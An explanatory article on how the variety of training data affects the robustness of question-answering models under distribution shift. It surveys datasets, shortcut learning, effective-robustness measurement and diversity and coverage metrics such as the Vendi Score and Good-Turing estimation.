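# How the diversity of training data affects the robustness of question-answering models

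## Question-answering models, distribution shift and varied training data

Question answering is the task of correctly answering a question asked in ordinary language. Nearly all the programs that do it today are neural networks trained on large collections of questions and answers, usually after earlier training on general text. Such a model can do very well on new questions from the same source as its training examples but badly on questions from other sources. The usual remedy is to collect more examples. Another option is to make the examples more varied without increasing their number, but the evidence on whether variety alone helps is mixed.

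### Three settings

In *extractive question answering*, the model receives a question and a passage and has to answer with a span of words from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an encyclopedia passage on the weather, in which precipitation "falls under gravity". For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the right span is "gravity". A typical extractive model estimates the probability that the answer starts at each word in the passage and the probability that it ends there, then returns the span with the highest product of start and end probabilities.

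Outside a test, questions don't come with the right passage, so *retrieval-based question answering* searches for passages before extracting an answer. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) presents a system called DrQA, which picks five articles from the five million in English Wikipedia and runs an extractive model over their paragraphs. If the question is which U.S. state has the motto "Live Free or Die", the search should find the article on the motto, and the extractive model should pick out "New Hampshire". Such a system can fail at either step, and no extractive model can find an answer that the retrieved articles lack. The five articles contained the answer for 86.0% of questions from the TREC competitions and 70.3% of questions about films.

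In *closed-book question answering*, the model gets only the question. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) took T5, a Google language model trained largely by filling in blanks in web text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) to answer from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the web text included a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882, the model may be able to answer "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" without a passage. They compare this to a closed-book exam, and retrieval to an open-book one.

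The same language model can answer questions either closed-book or with a passage supplied. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested both conditions on nanochat, a family of small language models. Larger models answered more questions correctly closed-book, and every model improved when given a passage containing the answer, though larger models improved less. An extractive model therefore needs training data with many kinds of passages and questions, while a closed-book model must also have learned the fact itself from that data, in a form that a question can elicit.

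(Extractive models may look like relics next to current chat systems, but people still use them a great deal. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, picked out five popular ones, all trained on SQuAD alone, which together had over 2.4 million downloads a month.)

### Scoring an answer

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a pair of answers that shows the difference. Say the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words and the model's answer has two. The two strings differ, so EM is 0. Both of the model's words occur in the reference, so precision (the share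 of the answer's words that are right) is 2/2 = 1. Recall (the share of the reference's words that the answer contains) is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

When a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts, and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. People scored 77.0% exact match (EM) and 86.8% F1 on SQuAD's test questions, losing points mostly because they included more or less of a phrase than the reference answers did.

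Automatic scoring can substantially underestimate the accuracy of closed-book models. Roberts and colleagues manually checked 150 T5 answers that had been automatically marked wrong. Twenty were correct but phrased differently from the reference answers, and another twenty were correct but missing from the reference list. Seventeen were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article the questioner had in mind. Correcting for these problems raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8. Some apparent errors are therefore correct answers in an unexpected form, and how often this happens can change with the dataset.

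### The datasets that recur

Most experiments on training-data diversity reuse a few public datasets. *MULTIQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) and *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) describe all but the last of the datasets below. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses BoolQ.

| Dataset | What it contains |
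|---|---|
| SQuAD | About 108,000 questions that paid online workers wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph; version 2.0 adds 50,000 with no answer in the paragraph |
| NewsQA | Some 100,000 questions on CNN articles, by workers who saw only a headline and summary |
| TriviaQA | 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts, matched afterwards with Wikipedia or web text |
| HotpotQA | 113,000 questions that require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs |
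| Natural Questions | 300,000 real Google searches, with answers from Wikipedia pages |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions, each with a passage; 9,427 for training |

*NewsQA* (2016) presented its dataset as harder than SQuAD. Answers in both datasets are spans of text, which makes it convenient to train a model on one and test it on the other.

### Distribution shift

A shop might want to use a model trained only on questions about Wikipedia articles to answer questions about product reviews. One review reads: "Bought this to replace my old kettle, which lasted nine years. This one leaked by Easter." A customer asks how long the reviewer's previous kettle lasted. The review contains the answer, "nine years", but the model has seen little text like this in training. Wikipedia articles are not written in the first person, seldom drop the subject of a sentence, and rarely leave the reader to work out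 what "this one" is.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Data is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the training set and *out-of-distribution* if it doesn't. *Robustness* is how well a model keeps its accuracy under distribution shift. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. They kept the workers' instructions, the interface and the passage length the same, so little besides the source text differed. Models trained on SQuAD lost 17.4 F1 points on average on the reviews, compared with 3.0 for people.

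A new dataset usually differs in more than its text. Talmor and Berant distinguish differences in the language of the document, the language of the question, and the kind of reasoning required, and found that accuracy drops further as these differences accumulate. Some pairs of datasets come close to isolating one of them. TriviaQA has one version with Wikipedia pages and another with web snippets, both using the same pool of trivia questions, so switching versions changes the text. HotpotQA and WikiHop both require several steps of reasoning over Wikipedia, but WikiHop's "questions" are bare pairs of an entity and a relation. A model trained on HotpotQA got 10.2% of them exactly right, compared with 52.9% for one trained on WikiHop's own data. SQuAD and DROP have similar text and question wording, but DROP requires counting and arithmetic, and models trained on SQuAD did very poorly at both.

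Even a careful change of text also changes some of the reasoning that questions require. When Miller and colleagues labelled 192 questions from each test set by hand, 18.8% of the Amazon questions needed world knowledge to connect their wording with the passage, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD. But when they predicted the models' scores from the new mix of reasoning types, the change in mix accounted for virtually none of the drop.

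### Robust features and shortcuts

One reason a model can find "gravity" in an encyclopedia but not "nine years" in a review may be that it has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the standard test but fails under harder conditions. Sen and Saffari found a blatant example in a model trained on Natural Questions, which scored 50.3 F1 when given only the first word of each question, compared with 73.5 when given the whole question. "Who" calls for a person, so if the passage mentions only one person, the model can answer without the rest of the question.

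Joshi and He describe the distinction in terms of features, which are properties of the input. A *robust feature* has the same relation to the right answer in training and in use. A *spurious feature*, which is what a shortcut relies on, predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. They analyse a simple model in which the right answer *y* is +1 or −1. The robust feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean *yμ*ᵣ, and the spurious feature from another with mean *yμ*ₛ, where *μ*ₛ may change between training and use.

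If both means and both variances are 1, a linear rule fitted by least squares gives each feature a weight of 1/3, since nothing in the data distinguishes them. This rule is right 92% of the time. A rule that used only the robust feature would be right 84% of the time, so using the shortcut improves in-distribution accuracy. If the spurious relation then reverses, with *μ*ₛ = −1, the two features cancel and the fitted rule is right half the time, no better than chance. These figures assume unlimited training data, so more examples from the same source would not change the weights.

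### What "diverse" means

Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, define diversity as the variability of data across specific dimensions, so a dataset can be diverse in some dimensions but not others. For question answering, the dimensions that matter most are the source of the text, its topic, the wording of the questions, the type of question, the type of answer and the reasoning involved. SQuAD varies in topic, with articles on subjects from musical celebrities to abstract concepts, and in answer type, with answers that include dates, people, noun phrases and whole clauses. But all its passages come from Wikipedia, and all its questions were written by workers who could see the answer.

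Researchers often call a dataset diverse without defining the term. Zhao (2024), in *Position*, examined the use of "diversity" in 135 image and text datasets and called on curators to define and measure it instead of just claiming it. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) found that researchers still use several definitions and that some papers don't make clear which one they mean.

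Diversity is also different from size. One training set of 1,000 questions could consist of "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" and 999 light rewordings of it, while another of the same size could have no two questions alike, with questions about a birth date, the cause of rain, whether a kettle works on an induction hob, and which of two rivers is longer. A model could get every question in the Roosevelt set right by always giving the same date. If each question in that set were about a different person but kept its wording, the set would vary in topic but not in question type or answer type, and a model may do well on it by returning the first date in each passage.

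Nguyen and Ploeger borrow a distinction from ecology between richness (how many kinds there are) and evenness (how balanced the kinds are). Adding data never lowers richness, but it can easily lower evenness, as another 10,000 questions about birth dates would.

*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines quality relative to a target task, so a high-quality dataset contains correct examples that belong to that task. It defines diversity as how evenly the data spreads over everything possible, whatever the target. This definition of quality combines correctness with similarity to the target, but an example can have one without the other. For instance, a correct question and answer about the provinces of the Ottoman Empire is still a poor substitute for a question about a leaking kettle.

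### Why variety might help, and why it might not

One reason to expect varied training data to help is that a model trained on more kinds of question will meet fewer new ones in use. This doesn't require the model to generalise any better, because the shift itself gets smaller. For example, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on varied paraphrases reduced its failures on reworded questions, including questions from a dataset that had supplied none of the paraphrases.

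The other reason is that variety can break the coincidences on which shortcuts depend. Go back to the linear rule and draw half the training examples from a source where the spurious feature agrees with the answer and half from one where it points the opposite way. The correlation vanishes, least squares gives the spurious feature a weight of zero, and the rule is right 84% of the time on both sources. No extra examples were necessary. (It did cost something, namely the eight points that the shortcut was earning on the original source.)

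Combining datasets makes a model less reliant on shortcuts only if the datasets don't share them, and real datasets often do. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same model separately on several datasets and measured how far its accuracy fell on questions where SQuAD's known shortcuts don't apply. The relative drop was about 3% after training on SQuAD, but 15 to 16% after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA, another trivia dataset. Adding either of those to SQuAD would therefore give the model more examples that encourage the same shortcuts.

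When the number of training examples is fixed, adding variety can also hurt performance, because each example from elsewhere replaces one that might have resembled the target. Talmor and Berant compared 75,000 examples from a single dataset with 15,000 from each of five, and the mixture did 3.7% worse on average than the best single dataset. That is a modest loss, given that the best single dataset differs from target to target and can be identified only after testing. Some of the loss may also be due to too little training. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), language models with highly diverse training data began behind those with less diverse data and overtook them as training went on.

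Adding new sources to the training data also adds errors, and how much those errors hurt a model depends heavily on the dataset. When Sen and Saffari replaced 10% of the training answers with random strings from the same passage, the F1 score of a model trained on SQuAD fell only from 78.5 to 77.1, while that of a model trained on TriviaQA fell from 46.8 to 36.6.

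## Measuring how much a model loses on unfamiliar questions

Before anyone can say that varied training data made a model more robust, they need to know how much accuracy the model was losing without it. Comparing its SQuAD score with its score on some other dataset isn't enough, because the other dataset may be harder for everyone, people included. And if a change in training raises both scores, the model may have become better at question answering in general while staying just as sensitive to shift as before. The following procedure deals with both problems:

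1. Choose out-of-distribution test sets, preferably ones that differ from the training data in a single known respect.
2. Have people answer a sample of questions from every test set, including the in-distribution one. If people lose as much as models do, the new questions are probably just harder.
3. Score many models trained on the same data. Plot each as a point, with its in-distribution score on the horizontal axis and its out-of-distribution score on the vertical axis, and fit a line.
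4. Measure how far above or below the line the model of interest falls. This height is its *effective robustness*.

If the fitted line has slope *a* and intercept *b*, then

effective robustness = out-of-distribution score − (*a* × in-distribution score + *b*)

To judge a change to the training data, retrain the model and plot it again. If its point slides up along the line, the model has improved about as much on unfamiliar questions as its in-distribution gain would predict. If the point rises above the line, the model is losing less than before for its level of accuracy. (This only works if the new training data doesn't come from the same source as the test set. Add Amazon reviews to the training data and an Amazon test is no longer out-of-distribution.)

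### Four test sets from one pipeline

The Amazon test set was one of four that Miller and colleagues built with the same pipeline. The others used New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used. For each paragraph, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others answered them independently.

The researchers themselves served as the human baseline. Each practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the reference answers, before they together answered about 1,000 questions from each test set. The practice seems to have helped, since they scored 95.1 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 86.8 for the original online workers. They also ran over 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, each exactly as submitted.

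| Test set | Questions | Models' average loss (F1) | People's loss (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia set is there to rule out another explanation. Researchers had spent years choosing models by their SQuAD scores, so the best models might have suited that particular sample of questions. Write *L* for a model's average error, *S* for the original test set, *D* for the distribution that it samples, and *S′* and *D′* for the new ones. The difference in error then splits into three parts:

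*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S′*) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D′*)] + [*L*(*D′*) − *L*(*S′*)]

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, the effect of tuning models to one test set. The second is the *distribution gap*, the effect of changing the source. The third is the *generalization gap*, the random variation from drawing a new sample. It was small, about ±0.6 F1 on the new Wikipedia set.

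The distribution hardly changes on new Wikipedia articles, so a large loss there would point to the adaptivity gap. Models lost only 1.5 points on average, and their new scores rose linearly with their original SQuAD scores, without the flattening among top models that overfitting to the test set would produce. The best model lost 2.7 points, but so did people, who had not been selected for their SQuAD scores. Most of the loss on Reddit and Amazon must therefore come from the change of source.

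It is less clear what about the source causes the loss. Miller and colleagues tested several possible causes by reweighting SQuAD scores to match the mix of questions in each new test set. For example, if half of SQuAD's answers were noun phrases, on which a model scored 100, and half were places, on which it scored 75, its overall score would be 87.5. On a new test set with 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the change in mix alone would predict a score of 82.5. On Reddit, where the actual loss was 14.0 points, the change in answer types predicted a loss of only two or three. Syntactic divergence, which is how far the grammar of the question differs from that of the sentence containing the answer, predicted a loss of 1.9 points. The type of reasoning predicted almost no loss on either Reddit or Amazon.

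Malformed questions and answers don't explain the loss either. When the researchers removed them from the Amazon set, the average score changed by 0.09 points. Models lost proportionally less on questions that all the workers had answered the same way, so unfamiliar text seems to lower scores mostly on questions that are already hard or ambiguous. The categories that are easiest to count, such as answer types, explain little of the loss, so balancing them in a training set may not recover much of it.

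### A worked example

Miller and colleagues list SQuAD and Amazon scores for seven leaderboard models. Two are versions of XLNet, a language model that was then the best on SQuAD. Fitting a line to the other five gives

predicted Amazon F1 = 1.636 × SQuAD F1 − 70.8

The table compares this prediction with the actual scores of three models and of people. BiDAF dates from before large pre-trained language models became standard.

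| | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Loss | Predicted Amazon F1 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 55.5 | +0.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 84.8 | −3.1 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 84.8 | +7.3 |

XLNet-123 and BiDAF have about the same effective robustness. XLNet-123's loss is less than half of BiDAF's, but its higher SQuAD score accounts for nearly all of that difference. XLNet and XLNet-123, by contrast, have almost the same SQuAD score but differ by four points on Amazon. XLNet did worse still on the New York Times, where it lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match. The researchers suspected that unusual punctuation characters were the cause, but the loss persisted when they replaced those characters.

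Five models can illustrate the calculation, but they are too few to establish a trend. With the full set of models, the slope for Amazon was 1.36, and the line accounted for 89% of the variation in Amazon scores. The slopes for Reddit and the New York Times were 1.19 and 1.02. A slope above 1 means that each point gained on SQuAD comes with a gain of more than a point on the new test set, so the gap narrows as models improve.

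That narrowing depends partly on the scale. F1 can't go above 100, so a straight line fitted to raw F1 scores must fail somewhere. The researchers also tried a probit scale, which applies the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution to each score and so stretches differences near 0 and 100. The Amazon line then fitted better, accounting for 94% of the variation, and its slope fell to 0.95. On this scale, better models weren't closing the gap. People were far above the line on both scales.

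### What moves a model off the line

If all models fell on one line, raising in-distribution accuracy would be the only way to gain robustness. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) looked for exceptions in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, which covers more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the in-distribution dataset and 15 other datasets as out-of-distribution tests, including Miller and colleagues' four.

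Most of what they tried made no difference. Models with different architectures fell on the same line once fine-tuned in the usual way, and size wasn't strongly correlated with effective robustness. Updating only a small fraction of the weights didn't help, and neither did RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to improve generalisation. For these models, the SQuAD score alone was often enough to predict the average score elsewhere.

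The exceptions were models that had seen little or no SQuAD data. Some worked *zero-shot*, with only the passage and question in the prompt. Others used *in-context learning*, where the prompt also contains a few worked examples but the weights don't change. Both groups were well above the line. In GPT-style models fine-tuned on a few examples, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024. This fits the idea that models pick up a dataset's peculiarities from its training examples. (Some models trained on several datasets also rose above the line on Miller and colleagues' test sets, though many did not.)

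But higher effective robustness doesn't necessarily mean better answers. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, and the two scored about the same on the other datasets. Someone choosing between them for questions unlike SQuAD's would have little reason to prefer the in-context model, despite its higher effective robustness. It is also odd to call SQuAD in-distribution for a zero-shot model, which has never trained on it. Such a model's score may drop little on other datasets simply because the model had no special advantage on SQuAD.

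The trend also varied by dataset. Models scored about as well on the new Wikipedia set as on SQuAD, as expected. Gains on SQuAD came with much smaller gains on SearchQA, where most zero-shot and in-context models also lost their advantage. On DROP, which requires arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after passing about 70 F1 on SQuAD.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested whether any method that lets a model learn from fewer examples also makes it more robust, as the few-example results might suggest. They trained models on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results to compare models at the same in-distribution score. They then measured how many examples each model needed to reach that score (its *sample efficiency*) and how well it did out-of-distribution.

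In extractive question answering, larger versions of BERT, a Google language model, needed fewer training examples but were no more robust on average. The same was true of RoBERTa, a related model, when its pre-training text grew from 10 million to a billion tokens (words or word-pieces), although more pre-training text did help on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. In sentiment analysis, by contrast, both larger models and more pre-training text improved average robustness. A billion tokens is tiny by current standards, so this doesn't show that pre-training on far more text, or more varied text, leaves robustness unchanged.

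### When a test set rewards the same shortcuts

These measurements are useful only if the test sets reveal the failures that matter. Suppose a model answers every "who" question with the first person named in the passage. If that person is usually the right answer in both the training data and a test set from a different source, the model will do well on both. Its small drop in score will look like robustness, even though it would fail on passages where the right answer is someone named later.

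Many real test sets have this problem because they share SQuAD's shortcuts. To see how much this distorts the results, Štefánik and colleagues ranked ten SQuAD models separately by accuracy on each out-of-distribution dataset and by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing the answer closest to words from the question.

Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 when they order every pair of models the same way, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when they agree on none. For TriviaQA, τ was 0.81, so the rankings agreed on about nine pairs in ten. For SearchQA it was 0.25, and for Natural Questions it was 0.09, barely better than ordering the models at random. For SQuAD's own validation questions, which are not out-of-distribution, it was 0.70.

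A bad choice of test set can therefore be worse than no shift test. The model that did best on Natural Questions, a version of T5, lost an average of 4.65% of its accuracy where the shortcuts fail, compared with 3.61% for the model least reliant on them. The absolute difference is small, and the five shortcuts are only the ones researchers know about. Natural Questions may be measuring some other weakness. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that it and SearchQA mostly test whether a model can handle their unusual formatting, such as markers between sections of text.

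Averaging over many datasets didn't solve the problem either, since the average did no better than AdversarialQA alone and slightly worse than TriviaQA. A good test set also isn't necessarily good training data. TriviaQA was the best of the six at revealing reliance on shortcuts, but training on it strongly encourages that reliance.

### Current models

Current language models have largely saturated SQuAD itself. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without fine-tuning, on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. They scored 85.2 and 86.7 exact match, close to the human score of 86.8 on the official test set. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, reached 94.2 after fine-tuning.

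Much of the first two models' loss came from the scoring. When another language model judged whether the passage supported the non-matching answers, both totals rose to about 98. Those totals may be a little high, since the judge also accepted over 90% of the two models' answers to questions marked as unanswerable. Either many of those labels are wrong or the judge was lenient.

Two other old tests, MMLU and BoolQ, are also nearly saturated. Several models score above 90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers no longer report MMLU scores for models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) found that on tests models have almost mastered, such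 as BoolQ, their answers stay much more consistent when the wording changes. The study didn't test what happens when the text comes from a different source.

Saturation is a problem for measuring effective robustness as well as for leaderboards. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when its top models are near the ceiling and no longer statistically distinguishable. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top scores bunch together, and 29 of the 60 tests examined scored 0.7 or more. If every model has nearly the same in-distribution score, the points on the plot form a vertical stack, and no sensible line can be fitted through them. SQuAD can still show that old models lose accuracy under shift, but SQuAD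 scores are no longer much use as the horizontal axis for new models.

High scores on the old tests also don't show that newer models handle shift well. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced passages in nine reading tests with versions that Wikipedia editors had since revised, keeping only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the text. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set of 234 SQuAD questions, but these were chosen because older models had answered them wrongly after the edits. Across all the edited SQuAD passages, the older models lost at most about 3% of their F1, even on answerable questions.

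Harder tests produced larger losses without such selection. Thirteen open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters lost an average of 22% of their score on DROP and about 5% on HotpotQA. Some of the DROP loss may not reflect model errors, since editing a number in the passage can change the right answer to a sum.

In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, the same researchers, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), then asked whether losses grow as a passage drifts from the version a model saw in training. They used eight open models whose training text is public, so they could directly measure the similarity between the two versions. The models' accuracy generally fell as similarity fell, while people's accuracy showed no consistent decline. On BoolQ, a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's accuracy fell from 71.1% on the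 most similar passages to 12.5% on the least similar.

Since BoolQ has only yes/no questions, 12.5% is far worse than random guessing. This is probably because the researchers had excluded questions that the model got right without the passage, leaving those where its first guess was wrong. The model usually corrected that guess when the passage was familiar, but seems to have kept it when the passage was unfamiliar. However, these models are small and much weaker than the ones that have saturated SQuAD.

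What people ask also changes. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how this affects performance on real chatbot requests, which include questions but also many other tasks. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on requests from one period, place or group of users, and tested them on requests from another. A language model then compared their answers with those of a model fine-tuned on data from the target period, place or group.

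The models trained elsewhere lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was between groups of users. These percentages don't measure drops in accuracy, because a model can lose most comparisons while giving only slightly worse answers. Both models in each pair started from the same pre-trained model and had the same number of training examples, so the models trained elsewhere did worse because of whose requests their examples contained.

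## Measuring the diversity and coverage of a training set

Testing whether varied training data helps requires a way to tell which of two training sets is more varied. Well over twenty measures of diversity exist, and they can rank the same datasets in opposite orders. Most of them need only the training set, but checking whether it contains the kinds of questions people will ask also requires a sample of those questions.

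### Comparing words

The simplest measures use n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Distinct-n is low when the same phrases keep recurring. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Question Generation over Knowledge Base via External Natural Questions*, object that it measures duplication more than diversity. Distinct-n also can't show whether differently worded questions have different meanings. "When was Roosevelt born?" and "What is the birth date of Roosevelt?" contain eleven words, ten of them different, so distinct-1 is 10/11 ≈ 0.91. "When was Roosevelt born?" and "Where was Roosevelt born?" contain eight words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 5/8 ≈ 0.63. The first pair scores higher even though only the second pair asks for two different facts. Because common words recur more as a dataset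 grows, distinct-n is only useful for comparing datasets of about the same size.

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a score for how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. It takes each of the *N* examples in turn, uses all the others as references, and averages the results:

self-BLEU = (1/*N*) × Σ BLEU(example *i*, all other examples)

A lower Self-BLEU score means more variety. The metric is good at detecting templates, since a thousand questions of the form "When was ... born?" will score high even if each one is about a different person. But it has the same weakness as distinct-n, which is that a thoroughly reworded question scores like a new one.

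### Counting kinds and measuring distances

If every question has a type label, entropy measures how evenly the questions spread over the types. With *p*ₖ as the share of questions of type *k*,

entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of types. Four equally common types give 4. If 85% of questions are of one type and three others have 5% each, the effective number is 1.8. Entropy helps spot a lopsided mix, but it doesn't measure variety within a type. It also doesn't reflect that "what year" is closer to "when" than to "why".

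Embeddings make labels unnecessary. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. One option is to group nearby embeddings into clusters and count the clusters. The count shows how many groups there are but not whether one of them holds nearly all the data, and it depends on the clustering settings. (In k-means, a common method, the user picks the number of clusters in advance.)

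Another option is the average distance *d* over all pairs of the *n* examples:

average distance = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*(example *i*, example *j*)

The average distance between pairs of questions is a popular measure of diversity and easy to understand, but it can miss extreme repetition. Suppose a set of 1,000 questions contains 500 copies each of two unrelated questions. About half the pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated, so the average distance is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A set of 1,000 different questions, each moderately similar to all the others, can have the same average.

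Real datasets can also have the same average distance between examples even when one is far more repetitive than the other. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) built sets of 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a language model to follow requests. Sets made by repeating 100 distinct examples had an average distance of 0.634, the same as random samples from the full pool, but models trained on the random samples did far better.

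### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took their idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of species. Their version needs no species labels, only a way of scoring how similar two examples are:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical examples and 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Put the similarity of every pair into an *n* × *n* matrix *K*.
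3. Divide *K* by *n* and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the data that varies in one independent direction.
4. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Take four questions, of which two are identical and the rest unrelated. In *K*/4, the identical pair forms a 2 × 2 block with 0.25 in every position, and the eigenvalues of this block are 0.5 and 0. The other two questions contribute 0.25 each. The entropy is

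0.5 × ln 2 + 0.25 × ln 4 + 0.25 × ln 4 ≈ 1.04

and exp(1.04) ≈ 2.83. So the set has about 2.83 effective questions. The answer isn't 3 because one of the three distinct questions takes up half the set. If the first two questions were rewordings with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues would be 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05, and the score would rise to 3.33.

The Vendi Score also distinguishes the two sets of 1,000 questions that average distance couldn't tell apart. The set with two questions copied 500 times each scores 2. If every pair in the other set has a similarity of 0.5, that set scores about 63.

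Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, generalise the score so that the user can choose how heavily to weight rare kinds. At one extreme, the score is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which is 3 for the four questions above. At the other, it is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue, which is 1/0.5 = 2. None of these versions can detect a difference that the similarity function leaves out. If the embeddings reflect only topic, a first-person review of a kettle and an encyclopedia article on kettles may count as near-duplicates.

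### Coverage needs a reference population

*Coverage* is the share of the kinds of question asked in use that also appear in the training data, so it can only be measured for a specified use. For a model that answers questions for a kitchen shop, a training set with questions on chess, geology and tax law could have a high Vendi Score and still contain nothing about kettles. A set made up entirely of questions about kitchen goods would suit the shop better, despite its lower score.

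Diversity and coverage are easy to confuse. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of data methods for language models, describes diversity as "set-level coverage", meaning breadth of variation, but lists coverage of the inputs a model receives in deployment as a separate property. According to the survey, research on this second property has mostly concerned models that write code.

Coverage of a question-answering dataset can be estimated by hand:

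1. Draw a random sample of real questions from the place where the model will work.
2. Sort them into kinds along the dimension that matters, such as topic or reasoning. Have two people sort some of the same questions, to check that the kinds are clear.
3. Look for each kind in the training set, after deciding how many examples it takes to count as present.
4. Count the kinds that are absent, and the sampled questions that belong to them.

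Suppose a shop samples 200 customer questions and finds 50 kinds, of which 20 are absent from the training data. Those 20 are mostly rare and account for only 30 of the 200 questions. The training set therefore covers 60% of the kinds but 85% of the questions. The 85% figure is the better guide to how often customers will ask something unfamiliar, and the 60% figure gives an idea of how much more data the shop needs to collect.

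The shop's list of 50 kinds is probably incomplete. Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking, gives a simple estimate of what is missing:

share of future questions of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / questions sampled

If 14 of the 50 kinds turned up only once, the estimate is 14/200 = 7%. To see why this works, remove one question from the sample and ask whether its kind still appears among the other 199. It doesn't for exactly 14 of the 200 questions. Each removed question stands in for the next one a customer will ask, so about 7% of new questions should be of a kind not yet on the list. Even if the shop collects training examples for all 20 missing kinds, up to about 7% of future questions may still be unfamiliar. (Testers can apply the same formula to kinds of failure they haven't yet found.)

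With so few single sightings, the estimate could easily be off by three or four percentage points. It also depends on how finely the shop divides its questions. If every question counted as its own kind, all 200 would be single sightings and the estimate would be 100%. The sample must also come from the same source as the future questions. Applying the formula to SQuAD's questions would estimate how many kinds of question in SQuAD's own source are missing from the dataset, but would be of little use for estimating what it lacks of Amazon customers' questions.

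### Neuron coverage

Software engineers measure how much of a program's code a set of tests runs, and neuron coverage adapts this measure to neural networks. The original version measures the share of a network's neurons (its individual computing units) that at least one test activates beyond a threshold. A finer version divides the range of values each neuron takes on the training data into bins and measures the share of bins the tests reach. Both versions measure coverage against the inside of the model, so they don't need a sample of real questions for comparison.

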